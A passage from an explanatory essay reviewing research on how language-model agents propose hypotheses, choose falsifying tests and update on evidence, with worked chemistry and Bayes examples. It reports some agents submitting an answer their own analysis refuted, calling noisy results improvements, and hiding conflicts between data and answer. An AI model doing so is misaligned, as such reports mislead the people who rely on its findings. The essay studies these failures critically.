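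Each model made as many proposals as there were hypotheses to find. Random draws with replacement from a list of *n* hypotheses would, after *n* draws, miss any particular one with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% for a long list, and so would recover about 63% of the list on average. The models recovered roughly the same share, even though their input included their earlier proposals and they could have avoided repeating them.

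Asking for more hypotheses didn't reliably help. Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models on the hardest task, which was to find logical rules for how two parents' traits combine in their offspring. The changes in recovery ranged from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 1.8.

The models also favoured simple rules. In one comparison, none of the seven models found any of the valid rules with more than three logical operations. When the researchers asked for rules of a specified complexity, four of the models found some of these more complex rules, but GPT-5 found fewer valid rules overall because it found fewer simple ones. Favouring simple explanations is a handicap when the aim is to list the possibilities, because complex hypotheses left off the list can't be tested. The same preference is often sensible when choosing which explanation to believe.

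Chen and colleagues also tested the models on data from yeast experiments on six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis that fitted the results, while three of the seven models produced no valid ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may manage longer lists.

### Rejecting every option

A model that chooses explanations well should also be able to reject all the candidates when none of them explains the evidence. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests this using Peirce's early, syllogistic version of abduction. In one item, the rule is that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The model can answer that the balls were in the bag, that they weren't, or that neither is a good explanation.

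The right answer here is that the balls were in the bag. If the rule were instead that all white things were in the bag, it would still follow that the balls were in the bag. But this wouldn't explain why they are white, so the right answer would be "neither". Half of the 216 items are of this kind.

Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 41.7% of the abductive items right, compared with 72.2% of matching deductive ones. It chose correctly on more than 80% of the items that had a good explanation, but on none of those where the correct answer was "neither". It may have been too ready to accept an explanation, or it may have mistaken a conclusion that follows from the premises for one that explains them. Eight worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's overall score on the abductive items to 75.5%, including 63% on the "neither" items, but lowered GPT-4's overall score to 28.7%.

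Abe and colleagues also looked for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable rather than by its form. GPT-4 got 47.0% of the abductive items right when the rule agreed with common sense and 34.8% when it contradicted it. With 66 items of each kind, this gap could be chance in one model, but the other three models showed gaps in the same direction. Such a bias could hinder research, where a true rule may sound wrong at first.

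The study provides little evidence about current models. It tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and it limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. A model that can reason through the three options before answering might do much better.

### Hypotheses for working scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, studied open research questions, which have no answer key. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted each paper's puzzle and background but not its hypothesis. A puzzle might be, for example, why borrowers repay more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's loan. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses, then sent authors five each from those generated for their own papers.

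The 6,749 scientists who took part were about 6% of those invited. Their 25,139 sets of ratings covered how novel each idea was, how easy it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would adopt it. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and rated them more probable but less novel. High ratings may therefore partly reflect familiarity, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

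Bao and colleagues also compared the ideas with each other, using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Models without built-in reasoning produced very similar ideas, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it was wider or narrower than the range of human ideas.

A null hypothesis says that there is no effect, no difference or no relationship. In the loan example, a null hypothesis would be that pressure from other group members doesn't affect repayment. Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, and every model did so even less often, including systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw few null results in training, since journals publish few. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

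These findings are relevant to the bad-lot problem, that the true explanation may not be on the list. If models tend to propose the same explanations, an agent that asks several of them for candidates improves its list less than it might seem, although reasoning models should be less affected.

The lack of null hypotheses matters because a surprising result is sometimes a fluke, and an agent that never considers this can then only choose between explanations of an effect that doesn't exist. But Bao and colleagues counted only the null hypotheses that models proposed without being asked, and a scaffold could require one on every list. No similar instruction could supply a missing cause or mechanism, because whoever writes the scaffold would already have to know what was missing.

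## Choosing tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong

A badly chosen test can make an agent's false hypothesis look stronger. The classic demonstration is a number game in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

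Suppose a player guesses that the numbers must rise by two. She tries 8, 10, 12, then 1, 3, 5, and hears "yes" both times. She tries 6, 4, 2, which breaks her rule, and hears "no". Most players would be confident by now, but she also tries 2, 4, 7. Her rule predicts "no", but the answer is "yes", so her rule is wrong. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Her first three tests could not have shown her the mistake, because both rules give the same answer for all of them.

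Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, though 21 found it in the end. Those six had tried eight triples on average before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who announced a wrong rule. Of those 22, 15 hadn't tried any triple that conflicted with their own reasons. Hearing that they were wrong didn't always lead students to a different rule. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that the difference between the first two, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule for the triples this student was trying.

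### A test expected to succeed can still refute

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987) interpreted it less harshly in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They call a test positive if the tester expects the case to have the property in question, and negative if the tester expects it not to. People do mostly run positive tests, but these can still refute the hypothesis. The agent's hot-water test for lead, for example, was positive, and the result refuted the hypothesis that lead was present.

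Which kind of test exposes a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for a player who believes that the numbers must rise by two:

| True rule | The player's hypothesis is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | Can't refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | Can't refute it |
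| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes it |

When the hypothesis is too narrow, every triple that fits it also fits the true rule, so positive tests always get "yes" and can't disprove it. When it is too broad, every triple that breaks it also breaks the true rule, so negative tests always get "no" and can't disprove it. When the hypothesis and the true rule only partly overlap, either kind of test can disprove the hypothesis, but not every triple will. For example, 8, 10, 12 fits both, so testing it would not show that the hypothesis is wrong.

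Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that positive tests would mislead people. Scientists don't know in advance which row of the table applies. Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is often a good habit under realistic conditions, especially when the property a hypothesis predicts is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 compounds kill a bacterium, and a hypothesis picks out 10 compounds, five of which do. Testing one of those 10 has a 50% chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong, while testing one of the other 9,990 has about a 0.05% chance (5 in 9,990).

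Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's game in which the experimenter labeled triples "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't. Players ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests of each.

### Language models at the same game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play a longer version of Wason's game. They count eleven models, but three of these are Qwen3 models tested both with and without built-in reasoning. Each game started with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, one of them the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and tested a new triple. It was told whether each triple fitted the hidden rule but not whether its guesses were right, and it succeeded if it stated the hidden rule at any point.

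With plain instructions, the models' success rates ranged from 6% of games to 73%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Between about 12% and 42% of a model's tests conflicted with its current guess, and models that ran more of these negative tests tended to succeed more often. But when Jhaveri and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, success rose while the share of negative tests fell. For the largest model, success rose from 33% to 41% and the share of negative tests fell from 33% to 12%. Reasoning must have helped the models in some other way, perhaps by helping them find better rules.

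The team then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of an earlier triple and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. Dual-Goal is the DAX and MED version of the game. The averages below weight every model equally:

| Average success | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
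| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the average for only the models with reasoning. Dual-Goal made the other models perform worse. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from negative tests. Under Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% of games, though it ran almost the same share of negative tests as before. The Think-in-Opposites instructions also include varying a feature to see whether it matters, which is good experimental practice whether the test is positive or negative.

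A further experiment suggests that thinking of the right rule is a large part of the difficulty. The team gave three Qwen3 models a list of rules that fitted the first triple and told them each was equally likely. With only five guesses and four tests, the models found the hidden rule in 69% to 79% of games. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the longer game, because five different guesses from a list of 12 would succeed 42% of the time without any tests. But the extra negative tests now made little difference to two of the models. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled the middle-sized model's ratio of negative to positive tests, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

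Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without special instructions, using tests that models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites. The largest Qwen3 model improved from 41% to 64% on the number game, and from 57% to 77% on a version of Gopnik's blicket puzzle. The smallest, trained on its own tests, hardly improved on blickets. But on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where it was told when its answer was wrong and could retry up to five times, it solved 60%, up from 33% before training.

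### A game built around narrow guesses

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed the game in *FALSIFYBENCH* so that a player's first guess would usually be too narrow. The player sees three items from a small category, such as vertebrates, and has to find a larger category that includes it, such as animals. The player has 20 turns and can use each one to test three more items or guess the category. Twelve models played 100 games each, and a separate call to the same model supplied the answers.

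GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, and GPT-5-Nano only 12%. Models without built-in reasoning ran negative tests between 18% and 34% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5.2-Chat. According to a statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games, a typical language model that receives accurate answers has an 88% chance of winning with only negative tests and a 10% chance with only positive ones.

This is a very strong relationship, but negative testing may not cause all of it. Most models did worst when the target category was "artifact", and they also ran the most positive tests there. A model that fails to generate a broader category may keep testing the narrow one it has. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at some point a rule about the words themselves, such as that all the items began with the same letter. A good test can refute such a rule but won't supply the right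 category.

The two studies measure negative testing differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. Jhaveri and colleagues report a ratio of negative to positive tests, where 1 means half of the tests were negative. I used shares above because they are easier to read.

One method translated each guess into code and ran it on the triple to see whether the triple fitted. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead had a model judge what the player intended. If a player guesses "all primes" and tries 5, 7, 9 in the belief that 9 is prime, the first method counts this as a negative test and the second counts it as a positive one.

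Bertolazzi and colleagues also object that the number-game study didn't track how each guess related to the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues anticipated this objection by saying that their rules are generally broad, but some aren't. In one game, the first triple is −1, −21, −81 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers end in 1. A model that guesses "all odd" needs a positive test, such as 3, 5, 7, to find its mistake.

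### Tests on which the candidates disagree

Both games track one hypothesis at a time. An agent with several candidates can instead look for a test whose result would depend on which candidate is true. After the white precipitate appears, the agent with the unknown ion has three candidates: silver, lead and mercury(I). It could add table salt to a fresh portion of the sample, but all three would again give a white solid, so the test can't eliminate any of them if the true ion is on the list. Hot water distinguishes lead from the other two, and ammonia gives a different result for each.

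Information theory puts numbers on this. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of candidates with probabilities *p*ᵢ is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

- Table salt leaves all three candidates, so the gain is 0.
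- Hot water has a one-in-three chance of leaving only lead and a two-in-three chance of leaving two candidates, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The gain is 1.58 − 2/3, or about 0.92 bits.
- Ammonia always leaves one candidate, so the gain is the full 1.58 bits.

Ammonia is therefore the most informative test, provided the agent acts on the result. But the calculation covers only the listed candidates, so it leaves out thallium.

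### Letting hypotheses pick the experiment

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a loop that chooses experiments by disagreement. A small language model proposes up to 20 hypotheses, and a program groups those with the same structure. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, reads a summary and suggests ranges of conditions worth exploring. Within those ranges, the program scores each possible experiment *x* by how widely the candidates' predictions spread:

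Δ(*x*) = standard deviation of log₁₀ *f*₁(*x*), …, log₁₀ *f*ₖ(*x*)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the candidate laws. Suppose one candidate says that a reaction's rate is 2*s*, where *s* is the concentration of the starting material, and another says that the rate is 20*s*/(10 + *s*), which levels off as *s* increases. At *s* = 0.1 they predict 0.200 and 0.198, and the score is about 0.002. At *s* = 90 they predict 180 and 18, and the score is 0.5. The system would choose the higher concentration, run the experiment there and refit the candidates. Once repeated fits to resampled data agree closely enough, it switches to experiments that determine the details of the leading candidate.

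Kabra and colleagues tested the system on simulated problems with a limited number of experiments. The table shows how often it found the correct form of the law or, for gene networks, the exact network:

| Problem | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered laws of physics | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% |

Performance fell substantially on all three when the team removed the step that selects experiments on which the candidate hypotheses disagree. But this step helps only if the candidates are good. One competing method selected experiments the same way but drew its candidates from a fixed, handwritten list. On the physics problems, it found the right law 11% of the time, compared with 24% for a method that fitted equations to data gathered without a hypothesis.

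The enzyme comparison is weaker than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the team scored LLM-AutoSciLab on 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, but the best competing method on only 38, three of them hard. On the easy tasks, the competitor scored 78% and LLM-AutoSciLab 56%. LLM-AutoSciLab could also keep a candidate as its final answer if that candidate had scored clearly better against the true law during the run, a check that a laboratory couldn't provide. The main experiments also had no measurement noise, which in real data can make a true hypothesis fail a test by chance.

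### Whether models recognise compelling evidence

The spread of predictions ignores how probable each hypothesis is, so a far-fetched one with extreme predictions can dominate the choice of test. Expected information gain avoids this, but it requires sensible probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can provide them. They assembled about 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data, for example that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. They gave the model up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

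Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would assign the true one the higher probability about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. Yet their probabilities were, on average, no more accurate than answering 50% every time, measured by squared error. Their probabilities tended to be too low, and the models changed them too much after each new result. The models also disagreed with biologists about which evidence mattered. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to measurements more directly relevant to the hypothesis.

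Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Ibis0, to give more accurate probabilities. For each candidate experiment, their program generates two possible results, one that supports the hypothesis the experiment directly tests and one that doesn't. Ibis0 estimates how likely each result is and how it would change the probability of the main hypothesis. The program then picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain.

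The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, about the uncertainty removed by moving from 50% to 73% confidence. When the researchers asked models to choose directly, the best result was 0.062 bits, about the same as moving from 50% to 64%. Random choice yielded 0.023 bits. The models therefore chose better than chance but missed much of the available information. Ibis0 did no better than the others at choosing directly, so accurate probabilities helped only when the program used them to calculate the gain.

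The size of the advantage is uncertain because a version of Ibis0 also measured how much information every method gained, and this may favour experiments that Ibis0 rates as informative. A drop in entropy also counts as a gain when the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. On a second measure, the probability assigned to the right answer as results came in, the method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5.

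## Whether agents use the evidence they gather

An informative test is useless if the agent doesn't act on the result. Ríos-García and colleagues, who built the simulated wet laboratory, ran agents more than 25,000 times to see how they handle evidence. The tasks came from eight areas of science and ranged from operating a real atomic force microscope to working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. Each agent used one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B) in one of two scaffolds (ReAct or structured tool calling).

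Agents generally did better when they could follow a known procedure than when they had to find an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully placed a molecule on a simulated catalyst surface every time. In the wet laboratory, using ReAct, it identified the ions in 60% of runs at the easiest level and 28% at the hardest, while GPT-4o identified them in 6% and 0%.

### From a trace to a graph

To study the reasoning behind these scores, the team converted 626 of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of a result) or commitments (answers that the agent holds to without enough support). It then linked the steps, backing each label and link with a quotation from the trace. The start of the metal-ion run would look like this:

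| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: a white solid forms | informs | Hypothesis: the ion is lead |
| Hypothesis: the ion is lead | leads to | Test: heat the solid in water |
| Test: heat the solid in water | produces | Evidence: the solid doesn't dissolve |
| Evidence: the solid doesn't dissolve | contradicts | Hypothesis: the ion is lead |
| Hypothesis: the ion is lead | updates to | Hypothesis: the ion is silver |

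A program then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. The link from the white solid to lead matches "evidence-led hypothesis generation", the pattern closest to abduction. The contradiction followed by the update matches "refutation-driven belief revision". If the agent had noted the contradiction and kept lead, the program would have found a contradiction without repair. If the agent had drawn nothing from the undissolved solid, that observation would have counted as ignored evidence.

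The abduction pattern is looser than Peirce's schema because its "informs" link requires the evidence to be relevant to the hypothesis but doesn't require the hypothesis to explain the evidence. For example, an agent that proposed lead because nine of the last ten bottles contained it would fit the pattern, although Douven would call that inference induction.

### How often each pattern appeared

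The table shows the percentage of traces that contained each pattern at least once. The figures for individual models are averages over the tasks.

| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence led to a hypothesis | 65% | 63% | 78% | 51% |
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
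| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests converging on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that abduction does occur in these agents, but that testing and revision mostly don't follow it.

One trace shows the failure clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal reflects the number of hydrogen atoms producing it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can be wrong.

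The team's example of ignored evidence is more debatable. A tool gave the agent a list of 20 possible structures, including the right one, and the agent then tried structures one at a time. The team says the agent never consulted the list, but the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on the methyl esters, so it made at least some use of it.

### What a rate per trace can hide

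A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent does so even once, so longer traces are more likely to be counted. An agent that overlooks one result in 20 would ignore evidence at least once in 54% of traces with 15 results, and in 86% of traces with 39. Agents wrote about 15 messages per run when inferring electrical circuits and 39 in the wet laboratory, so differences of this size are realistic. Trace length may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignored evidence. The same rule also makes agents look better at using evidence, because a trace counts among the 65% if evidence prompts a single hypothesis.

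Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time", but that figure is a share of all traces, including those in which no result contradicted a hypothesis. The 71% of traces without an update also include any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise.

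A fairer comparison is between contradictions that led to a revision and those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. The figures were 21% and 24% for GPT-4o, and 13% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. They suggest that the agents responded to contradictions much more often than 26% of the time, though they don't give an exact revision rate because some traces may contain both patterns.

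The labelling rules also make evidence more likely to be labelled as ignored. They allow no direct link from evidence to the next test, so an agent that found that the solid did not dissolve in hot water and then went straight to ammonia, without writing down why, could count as having ignored the result. The labelling model was told to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored. It could also miss links between distant messages, because it read them in windows of 20 that advanced by 15. Messages 15 and 21, for example, never appeared together.

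Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the items and with the model on 95.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.067, but it can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same verdict. An adjusted version gave 0.853. The experts seem to have judged only the labels and links that the model had assigned. If so, their agreement provides little information about the links it missed.

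The appendix also gives conflicting rates of revision after refutation. Its text reports 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table it refers to lists 41% and 21%. The text may describe an earlier round of labelling, since the team rewrote the labelling instructions during the project. If rewording the instructions can change a rate tenfold, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

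A separate analysis, which used labels from experts instead of a model, supports part of the team's conclusion. The experts marked notable behaviour in 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They found 1,465 cases in which an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 176 in which it recognised a dead end and changed course. But they also found 1,433 attempts to validate a result and 276 places where validation was missing. The agents seem to have been better at checking their work than at changing direction.

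Ríos-García and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human chemists, so it is unclear how far the agents fall short of ordinary scientific practice, as opposed to an ideal version of it. Chemists surely record some readings they never use too, and most of Wason's students announced a wrong rule before finding the right one.

### Counting by opportunity

The rates also describe models that are no longer current, and the graph analysis doesn't appear to have been repeated on newer ones. The closest study, *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), built similar graphs from 119 recorded runs. It divides the number of times an agent responded properly by the number of times it had occasion to, so a long trace isn't at a disadvantage.

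In most of these runs, an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. When results contradicted one of its ideas, GPT-5.6 repaired the idea or explained the failure 43% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 67% of the time. GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 fell in between, though Fable's figure comes from a single run. These rates probably understate how often agents revise their ideas, because an agent gets no credit for dropping a refuted idea without saying why, even when that is good reasoning, as dropping lead after the hot-water test would be.

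Shi and colleagues also found that agents used their results but read too much into them. In some runs, agents tried to beat a speed record for training a language model. Only 16% of the experiments they described as improvements beat the run's best result so far. Repeating an experiment without changes shifted the score by more than most of the agents' changes did, so many of the supposed improvements were noise. About 60% of the follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on one of these false improvements.

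### Whether the model or the scaffold is responsible

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the base model. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from multiple-choice questions, then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from those abilities, the task and the scaffold. They report that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. In the appendix, they give 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning ability together, with a range of 41.4% to 48.8%. Most of the rest comes from differences in task difficulty.

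If researchers compare similar versions of one factor and very different versions of another, the first will explain little of the variance, even though versions they didn't test might matter. The two scaffolds here were simple and alike, and the team says it left out more elaborate designs, such as separate planners or several cooperating agents. Its claim that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the failures is therefore too strong.

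Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B always succeeded at the catalyst-surface task under structured tool calling but never under ReAct, probably because it often made formatting errors. The fitted statistical model gives each scaffold the same effect for all three language models, so it can't represent a scaffold that suits one language model but not another.

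The team also replayed the tool calls from part of a recorded run, then let the agent continue. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. On procedural tasks, replaying the first one or two steps of a successful run raised the success rate. On the spectra, ion and chemical synthesis tasks, only replaying a nearly complete successful run helped. When agents continued from a nearly complete failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time on the spectra and ion tasks.

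The team sees this as further evidence that the fault lies in the model, but there are other explanations. The first steps in the wet laboratory may be routine ones that the agent would have taken anyway, such as listing the reagents. Replaying a nearly complete successful run may almost reveal the answer, and replaying a nearly complete failed run may use up most of the sample. The reported results are also success rates, which don't show whether the agents ignored less evidence after a good start.

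Other studies suggest that scaffolds can change how agents reason. Takahara and Mizoguchi found that a planning agent spent no steps updating its beliefs, whereas a scaffold that required updates produced the full cycle. Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, had GPT-4o and six open models discover equations by changing variables and observing the output. The models did poorly on their own but significantly better with a scaffold that included instructions to change one variable at a time, interpret each result and then propose an equation. But this scaffold also provided feedback on whether their equation was right and let them try again, so the improvement can't be attributed to the guidance alone.

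### Whether a trace shows the reasoning

All the graph studies rely on what agents write. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News, compares a reasoning model to someone whose trainer is supervising by phone. The person can make sounds of effort and report ten crunches without doing any. He and others have found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give correct answers, which suggests that the steps needn't describe how the model reached its answer.

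An agent can also use a result without mentioning it. Shi and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on whether their experiments yielded interpretable results, and gave Claude Opus 5 0.08 and GPT-5.5 0.51. They explain that models score low on this measure when the record omits their reasoning, and that their method can't tell unwritten reasoning from reasoning that didn't happen.

A trace is therefore better evidence of some failures than of others. If a trace doesn't mention a result, that is weak evidence that the agent ignored it. The evidence is stronger for the agent that ruled out the isopropyl ester and then submitted it, because the refutation was in its history when it wrote the answer. Its answer contradicted its own stated finding, regardless of what the network was computing, and its excuse about simulations would have applied equally to a simulation that agreed with its answer.

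Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, argue more generally against relying on a single run. Two agents could produce the same trace and answer from the same data, even though only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had supported a different one. Because their traces are identical, the only way to tell the agents apart is to change the data.

### Changing the evidence

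Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they removed the relevant evidence from one copy of the data and changed it in another so that it pointed to a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. They also shuffled the data without changing the evidence, which altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

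The three Claude models tested (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, the models followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data and also responded to both changes. Two GPT-5.6 models had similar results.

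In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agent didn't conclude this from the data, but the choice wasn't unreasonable, since PECAM1 is the right answer and the agent had to choose something.

Keeping the original answer can also be reasonable when the data favour another. Someone who gives the textbook answer odds of 99 to 1, and then sees data that favour another answer by 20 to 1, should still prefer the textbook answer by about 5 to 1. But a scientist in this position should report the conflict, and in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned one. The agents may have detected a problem, because only 13% of these runs included a claim that the data fully supported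 the answer.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes. The evidence was the same, but the models could no longer recall what each gene does:

| Claude models, ten questions about genes | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Right on the original data and responded to both changes | 39% | 69% |

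The most informative result on whether agents can use evidence is that the same models followed it nearly every time when the names were hidden. They could evidently analyse the evidence, and what they remembered seems to have interfered when the names were visible, although replacing the names with codes also removed other cues. Ten questions are too few to establish a general rate, and each could be settled by a single statistic. The failures that Ríos-García and colleagues describe may be more common in long investigations, where the agent has to combine many results.

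What an agent remembers doesn't always override its evidence. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power 1.6. The agent's own analysis gave about 1.54, but it chose the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. In another world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent noticed that the orbit was slowly rotating, rejected Newton's law and found the right exponent. The study had only 22 graded trials, so these cases show only that both outcomes occur.

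Agents also shouldn't follow every result, because some results are wrong. The simulated research environment in *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gives agents a plausible but false result, which they can check by repeating the study. When the researchers showed models these false results out of context and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models did about as well as guessing.

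## Confidence as degree of belief: calibration, coherence and updating

An agent needs results to learn from, but some results are false, so it has to decide how far each one should change its beliefs. Bayesians think this depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how well it predicted the result compared with its rivals. Some scaffolds make the model write down such probabilities. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry, for instance, lets an agent declare a hypothesis refuted once its probability falls to 0.2. Such a threshold makes sense only if the number behaves as a degree of belief should.

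### Calibration and coherence

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. Of the hypotheses that a calibrated agent puts at 0.8, 80% are true. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort an agent's statements into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of true statements, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of statements in each band. An agent that always says 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

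A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose an agent knows that a bottle contains exactly one of three ions, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to silver, 0.4 to lead and 0.3 to mercury(I). These probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. We can check this without knowing which ion is in the bottle, but we need the true answers to measure calibration.

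An agent can be coherent or calibrated without being both, and an agent that is both can still be useless. Suppose the three ions are equally common. An agent that starts every sample with a probability of 0.98 for lead and 0.01 for each of the others is coherent but very badly calibrated. An agent that always gives each ion a probability of one third, whatever its tests show, is coherent and perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The agent that never learns scores 0.22, while one that reliably identified the ion would score close to 0.

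### Bayes' rule with the unknown ion

What the second agent lacks is correct updating. Bayes' rule says how the probability of a hypothesis *H* should change after a result *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the result, and P(*H* | *E*), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(*E* | *H*), the likelihood, is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true. P(*E*) is the overall probability of the result.

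Suppose the agent with the white precipitate assigns a probability of 0.5 to lead, 0.3 to silver and 0.2 to mercury(I). It heats the solid in water, and the solid doesn't dissolve. Silver chloride and mercury(I) chloride would certainly stay solid. Lead chloride should dissolve, but one time in ten the agent adds too little water and some of it remains.

| Ion | Before | Likelihood of an undissolved solid | Before × likelihood | After |
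|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Silver | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Mercury(I) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

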